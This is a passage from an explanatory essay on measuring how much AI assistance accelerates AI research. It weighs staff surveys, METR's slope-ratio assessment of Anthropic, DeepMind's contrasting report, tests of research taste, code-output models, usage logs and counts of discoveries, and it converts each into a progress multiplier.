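The difference matters for forecasts. Greenblatt expected AI to be able to do all of a company's coding in about four years, but would have cut that to about 1.3 years if the fourfold acceleration were real. Greenblatt therefore objected to Anthropic publishing the figure without giving the survey question, saying how long people spent answering, or clearly explaining how much the company believed the result. Outsiders couldn't check the claim by using the model, because Anthropic hadn't released it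 to the public.

Anthropic partly answered this criticism, perhaps unintentionally. In the original system card, it wrote that it took the fourfold estimate seriously and that the figure matched its experience. By June, according to The Decoder, the company thought the real gain was a bit lower and cited METR's research on overestimates, but it has not said how much lower.

The eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge is some evidence for a higher figure than Greenblatt's. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. But if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. Kwa's estimate also covers a slightly later period, when staff had used Mythos Preview for longer.

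Greenblatt's formula converts the competing estimates as follows:

| Estimate | Labor acceleration | Progress multiplier | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answer taken literally | 4 | 2.15 | 1.75 |
| Survey answer corrected from speed to value | 1.9–2.7 | 1.4–1.7 | 1.3–1.5 |
| Kwa | Over 2 | Over 1.5 | Over 1.3 |
| Greenblatt | 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.2 |

The survey provides little evidence about which of these estimates is right. A multiplier of 1.27 means that AI had sped up algorithmic progress by only 27%, while 2.15 means that AI had already more than doubled its pace.

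### A better question

METR recommends asking about the value of people's work, and asking managers or staff who study productivity, because they are closer to decisions about whether AI tools are worth their cost. For a manager at an AI company, the question might be:

> Think of the research your team finished two months ago, leaving out anything that has since turned out to be wrong. Suppose nobody at the company could use AI as an assistant, though you could still train and study models. Everyone would be used to working this way, you would have the same access to chips each month, and you could choose different tasks. How many months would your team have needed to produce results you consider equally valuable? Give your best guess and a range.

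This wording avoids several of the biases. Asking about equally valuable results keeps quick but unimportant work from inflating the answer. A whole month's output reflects the time people spent checking the AI's work, and the delay gives them time to find mistakes. The question also specifies that everyone is used to working without AI, so the manager doesn't imagine a team that is out of practice.

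The answer would be an estimate of the team's progress multiplier, because the imaginary team has the same chips and may take longer. Applying a labor exponent to it would count the compute bottleneck twice. To estimate serial labor acceleration, the survey could also ask how many times as fast everyone would have had to work without AI to finish in one month. By Greenblatt's formula, a manager who answers 4 to this second question should answer about 2.1 to the main one. A manager who answers 4 to both either thinks compute doesn't limit the team or hasn't considered whether it does.

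It is less clear who should answer the surveys. Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who understand the different kinds of uplift and have thought about them than from a representative sample. These employees will misread the question less often, but they may also share assumptions about how AI will develop. A company could survey both groups and publish the results separately. Greenblatt would also like an outside organization to run the surveys, ideally in the same way at every AI company.

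METR suggests giving people a reason to answer carefully. The median participant in its survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the benefit when their employees are more productive. It proposes asking employers instead, or actually taking away some participants' AI for a month. METR also wants to survey the same people repeatedly to compare the gains they expected with the gains they later report.

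Even with a well-designed survey, researchers would still have to work out how to combine the answers. Suppose a project used to spend half its time on coding and half on decisions, and AI makes the coders four times as fast but doesn't help the decision-makers. The ordinary mean of the two groups' speedups is 2.5, and the geometric mean is 2. But if each piece of work has to pass through both groups, the project goes only 1.6 times as fast. METR says it doesn't know how to get from individual answers to the speed of AI progress as a whole.

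As AI does more research without close supervision, some of its contributions won't belong to any employee or team. A survey that asks managers about their own teams could also miss much of that work, because managers can't report on what they don't see.

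## Can the multiplier be read from the pace of new models?

A company's new models result from all its research, including work that no employee could report in a survey. If AI is speeding up that research, the models should be improving faster than they used to. To check this, an analyst can score each model on a common scale, plot the scores against time, and divide the recent slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means that the models are improving twice as fast as before.

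This method doesn't require anyone to imagine working without AI. But the ratio measures historical acceleration from all causes, so researchers still have to work out how much of it is due to AI.

### Putting models on one scale

No single benchmark can track progress for long, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines many benchmarks. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness s, choosing the values that best fit all the known results:

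expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Two models that were never run on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models were run on both benchmarks.

Anthropic has its own version of the index, which it also uses for unreleased models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of these scores and put the recent trend at about 29 points a year. METR's slope ratio is 1.9, so the earlier trend was about 15 points a year.

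On the Epoch index, a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points. If Anthropic's version has the same scale, the effective compute of its models used to grow about tenfold a year and now grows about 85-fold. "Twice as fast" here means almost two tenfold increases a year instead of one.

### Anthropic's first slope ratios

Anthropic published slope ratios in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. They ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the analysis. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than AI, and it had found that staff claims of major contributions from the model were exaggerated. It also estimated that making staff four times as productive would fall far short of doubling overall progress. The company considered the ratio backward-looking because the scores reflected research that people did before they had Mythos Preview.

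Outsiders can't check the evidence about who made the discoveries, and Greenblatt disputes the estimate of how much productivity a doubling requires. The ratio is certainly backward-looking, so the April ratio couldn't have shown the new model's effect on research even if the effect was large. dprkay guesses that better pre-training methods take three to six months longer to show up in finished models than better post-training methods. A company that waits for the slope to change will therefore learn about an acceleration months after it starts.

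The April ratios also depended heavily on one very good model, Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about the jump in scores with that model, cites leaked information that it belonged to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If it used more compute than the trend would predict, later models might return to a slower pace.

A single jump can look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose a company's models normally gain 15 points a year, and one year an unusually large model adds another 12. The models gain 27 points that year, 1.8 times the normal gain, but only 15 the next year.

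### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

By autumn there were more models to plot, and Anthropic let METR examine them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

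METR published its assessment on November 5, 2026, with several estimates of the pace since October 2025 relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 |
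| METR's overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models. The ratio also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Alternative assumptions give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

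METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would suggest 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would suggest 1.4 is too low.

The benchmark data alone could therefore support almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling. METR settled on about 2 partly because of other evidence, most of which Anthropic didn't let it publish. Most of the team agreed with the conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, they had not expected substantial acceleration, so they weren't just confirming what they already believed. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

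### One jump or a steeper slope

METR used the unreleased models to help decide whether Mythos Preview was a one-time jump. It dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so that it could plot released and unreleased models on the same timeline. After Mythos Preview, the newer internal models kept improving faster than the old trend, which doesn't fit a one-time jump. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could fit a single jump with no other change in pace. Including the newer internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's earlier system cards, to 1.9.

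There could still have been a jump as well as a steeper slope. When dprkay allowed for both, the slope after Mythos Preview was 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the model, raised this to 1.69. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old one. There are too few models, and the errors in their scores are too large, to distinguish this from a pace that has been constant at twice the old one since October 2025.

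The earlier slope is uncertain too. Anthropic's models may have improved unusually slowly before late 2025, which would inflate the ratio even if the recent pace is typical.

### Was AI the cause?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but considers this subjective estimate substantially uncertain. It also thinks other factors probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

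Anthropic had been adding staff and compute for years, so these can explain an acceleration only if they began to grow faster or if each addition began to help more.

METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, the simplest explanation other than AI, was not the cause. Faster growth in experiment compute is still a possible cause.

Tadepalli's estimate that AI caused less than half of the acceleration depends on that gap. If Anthropic increased its experiment compute in proportion to its researchers' productivity, labor contributes 55% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale by Greenblatt's formula. If AI and the compute added in response to it together explain METR's 80%, AI alone contributes 55% of that 80%, or 44%.

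The choice between 44% and 80% depends partly on the question. Anthropic might never have needed the additional chips without AI, so in everyday terms AI caused the whole 80%. But the progress multiplier compares two projects with the same compute, so it should exclude the chips' contribution. The 44% is probably too low, though, because it assumes that Anthropic could increase its experiment compute as fast as AI sped up its staff. Chips are expensive, and the company also needs them for training and for serving customers.

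Hiring is another possible cause. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned it, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. But hiring would have had to speed up enormously to double Anthropic's pace by itself. Under the square-root rule and Greenblatt's formula, doubling the staff makes algorithmic progress only about 1.2 times as fast. A few exceptional hires could matter more than the formula suggests, since it treats all researchers as equally good.

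Most of the evidence METR could publish on AI's role comes from Anthropic's staff. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. In informal Slack polls, staff used emoji to vote on how much faster Anthropic's best internal model made them at their own work, and the average answer was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra points out that the figure is surprisingly close to the tenfold labor speedup that a sustained doubling of progress might require. But such polls probably overstate the gain, for the same reasons as Anthropic's earlier surveys.

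Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI. One researcher favored an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

### A new training method

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), by a pseudonymous writer, proposes an explanation that doesn't involve AI assistance. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast on the public Epoch index in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These models learn to work through problems step by step with large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Nobody credited coding agents with this speedup, because they weren't good enough yet.

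Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024. Their pace roughly doubled in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. If coding agents had doubled the pace of research, one might expect OpenAI, which also uses them heavily, to have sped up a second time, but each company sped up only once.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the length of tasks that AI can complete, provides some support for this view. It found that this length was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, which is also about twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. The essay predicted that the pace would fall again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable fraction of compute spending and spending on it could no longer grow so much faster than the total.

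This explanation fits METR's view that other factors mattered a good deal in late 2025, but it doesn't show that those factors still explain most of the acceleration a year later. A new training method could have started the acceleration, and AI could have kept it going as the gains from the method ran out. The comparison with OpenAI is also incomplete, because it uses only public models. At Anthropic, whether the data showed a steeper slope or a possible one-time jump depended on whether unreleased models were included.

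Anthropic's progress should slow in 2027 if reinforcement learning is the main cause, as that method matures, but should stay fast or speed up further if the main cause is AI assistance, as the models improve. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, which come closest to the quantity a progress multiplier describes. Anthropic also redacted key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR didn't publish separate figures for each stage of model training.

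Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

Outsiders can't tell how much of the 80% figure comes from data and how much from interviews or intuition. They could have tested the figure if all the evidence had been published, though that might not have settled the question. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain.

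METR disclosed other reasons for caution. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic has since proposed placing evaluators from several outside organizations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

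### From a slope ratio to a multiplier

The index reflects overall progress, and some of the acceleration has causes other than AI, so Anthropic's progress multiplier isn't 2 even if METR's figures are exactly right. Estimating the multiplier from those figures takes a few steps.

If we count Anthropic's old pace as 1, and half of it came from better algorithms and half from growing training compute, then each contributed 0.5. The pace is now 2. Training compute isn't growing any faster, so it still contributes 0.5 and algorithms must contribute 1.5. The pace rose by 1, so if AI caused 80% of the increase, it added 0.8, and algorithms would contribute only 0.7 without it. The progress multiplier is 1.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.1.

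The same calculation gives these multipliers for other paces and other views of AI's role:

| Pace relative to the earlier period | AI caused 44% of the increase | AI caused 80% | AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 5 |

The multiplier could be anywhere from 1.2 to 5. The top of that range is Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure for the superhuman coder, and the bottom is close to Greenblatt's estimate for April. If AI caused only 44% of the increase in pace, the multiplier is low even if the pace has tripled. Learning how much of the increase AI caused would therefore narrow the range more than measuring the pace more precisely.

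All these figures are too low if progress would have slowed without AI, and slightly too low in any case because Anthropic already had some help from AI in the earlier period.

### Why did Google DeepMind see no change?

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speedup in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more compute and organizational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

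In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, nevertheless called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. This doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. AI can contribute a lot to a steady pace if progress would otherwise have slowed, and its contribution may have grown since the report. Kavukcuoglu may also simply have been using a looser standard for what counts as a major factor.

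The two companies may really differ. In *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (Axios, 2026), a DeepMind employee said that Google didn't prioritize agentic coding while it was trying to defend its search business from ChatGPT. If Google's researchers started with weaker coding agents or adopted them later, AI would have sped up their work less.

But different measurements could also produce different results from similar progress. Each company has its own index, and a slope ratio depends on the baseline period. If DeepMind's pace rose in 2024, as OpenAI's did, an index that starts after the rise would show a steady pace. Anthropic's baseline predates its acceleration, so the same kind of change shows up as a doubling.

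In April, Anthropic had one model well above its trend and gave reasons for it other than AI's help, much as DeepMind did with Argon in October. Anthropic's later internal models made a lasting acceleration look more likely. DeepMind's next few models could do the same, or they could return to the old trend.

For a fair comparison, an outside organization would need to score both companies' internal models on the same benchmarks, date each model by when staff could first use it, and compare the same two periods for both. Until someone does this, the difference between "twice as fast" and "no significant speedup" is weak evidence of which company gets more help from AI.

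### What a capability index can miss

The slope ratio depends on how much progress a point represents at different levels of the index. Multiplying every score by ten would leave the ratio unchanged, but stretching only part of the scale would change it. If each point above the level Anthropic had reached in October 2025 represented half as much progress as a point below it, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 0.95, and the acceleration would disappear. Index points aren't a natural unit like meters, so an analyst has to assume how the difficulty of easy tasks compares with that of hard ones, which is why METR's alternative assumptions gave such different ratios.

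Scores also become less informative when models get nearly everything right. Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1:

| Model's capability | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 140 | 50% |
| 150 | 73% |
| 160 | 88% |
| 170 | 95% |
| 180 | 98% |

Going from 140 to 150 on the index raises the score by 23 percentage points, but going from 170 to 180 raises it by only 3. At Anthropic's recent pace, that second gain takes about four months, and a few questions with wrong answer keys could hide it entirely. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so this problem will get worse unless the company keeps adding harder benchmarks.

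Developers can also tune their models to the benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimize more for its internal benchmarks, which would raise its own index scores above those from independent tests. Tuning affects the slope ratio only if the amount of tuning changes, because adding the same number of points to every model leaves the slope the same. If tuning adds 5 points only to the latest model, a year's gain of 29 points includes 24 points of real improvement, and counting only those lowers the ratio from 1.9 to about 1.6.

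An index could also hide an acceleration. dprkay points out that people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models, and developers train models in response to benchmarks. This might make scores follow a straight line even when the underlying progress doesn't.

The biggest omission is work that is hard to score. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, whose results can be checked with a program or an answer key, and METR is uncertain how well it applies to other work. AI assistance may speed up progress most on well-specified tasks, because agents can try many changes and keep whatever raises the score. Models could then improve twice as fast on benchmarks while their ability to choose good research problems or notice misleading experiments improves only slightly faster than before.

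Revenue is one check that doesn't depend on benchmarks, since customers pay for help with all kinds of work. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth sped up mostly because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, became a larger part of the total, while OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold. A graph of the best AI model from any company can also bend upward when a company that was already improving faster takes the lead.

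## What do tests, usage records and counts of discoveries add?

Surveys rely on people's guesses, and new models improve for many reasons besides AI's help. Other evidence comes from tests of research skill, records of how AI companies use their own models, and counts of discoveries. Converting any of this evidence into a progress multiplier requires further assumptions, which often affect the result more than the data do.

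### A test of research taste

In *TasteVal*, the direct test of research taste, Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn give each participant a research problem, such as selecting training text for a small language model, and 40 hours of computing on one chip. The participant describes an experiment in words, and an AI coder, the same one for everybody, runs it and reports the results. The participant then decides what to try next.

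At least two human experts attempted each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with the best attempt. If the expert who made that attempt needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost about $280 each, while the experts' attempts cost about $9,100 each.

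If the AI's better choices of experiment save a company only experiment compute, Greenblatt's formula gives a progress multiplier of 2.3^0.45, or about 1.45. If they also save labor in the same proportion, the multiplier is 2.3. Both figures assume that the company's researchers are about as good as the experts in the test and that they leave every choice of experiment to the AI.

Participants in the test also see a score after each experiment, whereas researchers at a company often have to work out for themselves how to tell whether an idea is helping. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. If Opus 5.5 lost the same proportion, its multiplier would fall from 2.3 to about 1.1, only slightly better than the experts'. This comparison puts the model at a disadvantage, because the experts could see their scores.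 With only four problems, the drop could also be due to chance.

The best experts were more careful than the models about random variation. They measured early on how much a result changed from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The humans and models differed less in originality. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified had a component that was new to the research literature, and neither did any of the human submissions.

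The best models' compute multiplier has recently been doubling every three months, and this rate matters most for forecasts. The models' final scores, measured relative to the experts', doubled only every 14.6 months, and their growth did not speed up. The two measures can diverge because progress on a problem flattens out. If an expert gains almost nothing in the last 20 hours, a model that is only slightly better can match the expert's final score in half the time.

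To apply the trend to AI companies, Jaffe and Sherburn assume that taste improves as much with each point of general capability at those companies as in the tests, even though the companies run much larger experiments, and many at once. For one calculation they also assume that the ability to choose research problems, which they didn't test, improves at the same rate. Putting their trend into the AI Futures Model then raises the estimated chance of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

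### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has compared Claude with its researchers at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude "matched" the researcher's judgment about what to do next 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the 64% as a win rate. The difference matters because a model that only agreed with the researcher 64% of the time might add nothing.

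Converting even an accurate win rate into a speedup requires knowing the time saved per decision. Suppose a better choice saves a day and a worse one loses a day. Making the better choice 64% of the time then saves an average of 0.28 days per decision. With one decision per step, the research goes 3% faster if each step takes ten days and 16% faster if each takes two. Nobody has published how much time these decisions actually save.

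A researcher who can predict how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their study. A simple guess is that the score will be the same as last time. The best models have closed about half the gap between that guess and the most accurate prediction possible. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it in late 2030, a much slower pace than the three-month doublings suggest.

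Anthropic's older tests are now largely too easy for its models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, its models were already close to the top score on all of its automated tests of AI research. A test that every new model passes can't measure how much better the latest one is, so it gives only a lower bound on research skill.

### Why 90% of the code doesn't mean ten times the speed

If AI writes 90% of a company's code, that does not necessarily mean its researchers work ten times as fast. The table shows how long the work a researcher used to do in a 40-hour week would take with AI. Each row adds a complication to the one above.

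| Assumption | Hours | Speedup | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole job was coding, and AI's code takes up none of the researcher's time | 4 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Only 20 of the 40 hours were coding | 22 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Checking AI's code takes a quarter as long as writing it | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Of every 90 lines AI writes, 50 are ones that nobody would have written by hand | 33 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

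AI writes 90% of the code in every row. The last column uses Greenblatt's labor exponent of 0.55.

In October 2025 Redwood Research guessed that engineers at such a company would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. A reader objected that developers at good companies take responsibility for the quality of what they merge. That should keep out bad code, but developers may still build well-written tools that nobody needs. Anthropic's experience fits the guess so far. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in August that Claude produced a "large majority" of its new production code, but it didn't think its research was going twice as fast.

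The speedups in the table are somewhat too low because they are based on the researcher's old mix of work. When code takes less time to write, it makes sense to write more of it.

### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa allows for this in a note called *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*. The note starts from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge. In the simplest version, the value of research is code output to the power β times all other output to the power 1 − β, where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI speeds up nothing but coding, and β is one half, then:

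uplift = 8^β = √8 ≈ 2.83

This uplift is a serial labor acceleration. The formula assumes a particular answer to how well additional code can make up for other work, so Kwa repeated the calculation for a range of answers, using the CES function. As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution, and g is how many times as fast AI makes coding. If researchers divide their time in the way that gets the most research done, then:

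growth in code = g^σ / uplift^(σ − 1)

| σ | Coding speedup needed (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes from row to row. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also leave them far more time for everything else. A modest speedup is enough to explain the increase if code is a good substitute, because researchers would then spend nearly all their time coding. These two effects cancel almost exactly when code output has grown by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to eight. With larger increases, the uplift depends more on σ. At 30 times as much code, the same equations give an uplift of 3.5 when σ is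 0.5 and 8.5 when σ is 2.

The result is much more sensitive to β. Kwa uses 0.5 because it is roughly the median of what people say is reasonable, and acknowledges that a fuller analysis should vary it. The uplift is 1.9 if β is 0.3 and 4.3 if β is 0.7.

The quality of the code matters too. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. Correcting for AI's wordier code as well lowered it to about 1.8 to 2.1. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on a single metric. Rush points out that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains without the excess has very little value, useful code has grown only about 2.5-fold. The simple formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6.

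Kwa doubts that wordiness explains so much. Code output per person was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code. It then rose to 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring. AI may also help with work other than coding, which the calculation leaves out. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5. Greenblatt's formula converts that into a progress multiplier of 1.65, and an uplift of 1.6 into a multiplier of 1.3. The code records therefore fit a moderate multiplier better than a very high one, but they don't show whether AI has sped up algorithmic progress by a third or by two thirds.

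### Work that AI leads

Anthropic's 26% figure covers all research and development work, not just code. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and Slack messages from July 2026 and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude then investigated how staff did each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how far AI had automated it, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

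In August, AI led 26% of the work, meaning that it did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. METR's simple model converts the automated share of tasks into a multiplier, which is 1.07 if only the 26% counts as automated and 1.6 if the whole 90% does. Neither figure is quite right, because collaboration saves some but not all of the human labor.

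The 26% also relies on Claude's grading of its own contribution, which may be too generous, and the tasks it leads may be the less important ones. Anthropic drew the list of tasks from a month when staff were already using AI heavily, so it may include work that exists only because AI made it easy. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research considers any measure of the "fraction of work done by AIs" nearly useless because having AI changes what work a company does.

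According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company was using more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Until June, the company's AI agents had worked fewer hours in total than its research staff. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for each day a person worked.

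If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI would in effect have 4.1 times as many researchers. Under the square-root rule and Greenblatt's formula, that gives a progress multiplier of about 1.5. The multiplier would be 1.08 if an agent's day were worth a tenth of a person's, and 1.9 if it were worth three times a person's. OpenAI's data on success rates don't show how much an agent's day is worth, but they suggest that agents still depend on people. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

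OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since it began counting in January 2025. Its supply of compute grew a lot over the same period, so AI can't account for all of the increase. The company doesn't expect overall progress to rise as fast as these measures.

Detailed logs might help estimate the value of a day's work by an agent. METR (2026) had an AI estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for each task in 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of METR's own staff. Dividing these estimates by the time people spent gave speedups of 1.5 to 13 times. These figures are an upper limit on the gain in productivity because they cover only work that people chose to do with AI, including "Cadillac tasks", which they would not have done without it.

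### Has AI sped up discovery?

If AI makes research faster, discoveries should become more frequent. In *How much has discovery accelerated?*, Cunningham and Rush (2026) collected public records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms and looked for a change in the rate of discovery around January 2026.

Security flaws show the clearest change:

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | In 2026 | Annual pace relative to 2025 |
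|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8× |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11× |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8× |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5× |

These ratios are historical accelerations in the number of flaws and don't measure how important the flaws are. Across all software, recorded flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months. The number that attackers were known to exploit rose only 10%, though exploitation often comes later. People have also spent far more money looking for flaws. If a company spends ten times as much on the search and finds eight times as many flaws, the search hasn't become more efficient.

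Mathematics has probably sped up too. New combinatorics papers on the preprint server arXiv rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. But paper counts are a poor measure of discovery, and Brand (2026) found in *Where is the acceleration of science?* that arXiv papers don't seem to contain more figures, tables or theorems than they used to. Solutions to problems on lists of famous open problems are better evidence of value. By August, Cunningham and Rush could find three such problems that AI had helped to solve in 2026, which they considered weak evidence of acceleration.

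The algorithm records come closest to measuring a progress multiplier, and none of the seven shows a clear acceleration. Two are contests to train a small AI model as fast as possible. AI has set records in both, including a 23% cut in the time to train an image classifier, but gains of that size are not unusual in that contest. The chess program Stockfish has kept improving at about its usual rate. The best known limit on how fast computers can multiply very large matrices has hardly moved since 1990, and people made every improvement.

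Cunningham and Rush find this puzzling, since several groups have reported that AI can improve algorithms cheaply. AI companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret. At least one also limits how much its public models will help with building advanced AI, so outsiders in these contests may have had weaker help than the companies' own staff. The size of each discovery also matters. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, but this shortened the training by only 1%.

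The flat records are therefore weak evidence against a high multiplier inside AI companies. They are better evidence that success in one field doesn't automatically carry over to another, and that AI's record in mathematics or security is a poor basis for estimating the multiplier for AI research.

### What companies could disclose

AI companies already have most of the missing numbers or could easily collect them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes 14 metrics and rates headcount, the division of compute and capital's share of research spending as relatively easy to track. Records of how researchers spend their time would take somewhat more work to collect, but they would be especially useful for estimating the multiplier because they would replace Kwa's guess about β and narrow the range for σ.

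*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks companies for the growth rate of their algorithmic efficiency and how they divide their research budget among people, data, experiments and running AI. It also asks for the share of technical advances that AI produced. That share converts into a multiplier more directly than any of the usage figures. If AI produced 40% of a year's algorithmic progress and people would have produced only the other 60% without it, the multiplier is 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. It would be lower if people would have made some of AI's discoveries themselves, and higher if AI also helped people make theirs. A company would have to decide how to divide the credit for joint work, but it could judge particular discoveries instead of imagining a whole year without AI.

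Companies have begun to publish one measure of the result, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI released a graph of its models' loss in November 2026, and Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Unlike a benchmark, loss has no maximum score for models to reach. But it falls with more compute as well as with better algorithms, and outsiders would need to know each model's training compute to separate the two effects. Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, which may have caused much of Anthropic's speedup in late 2025.

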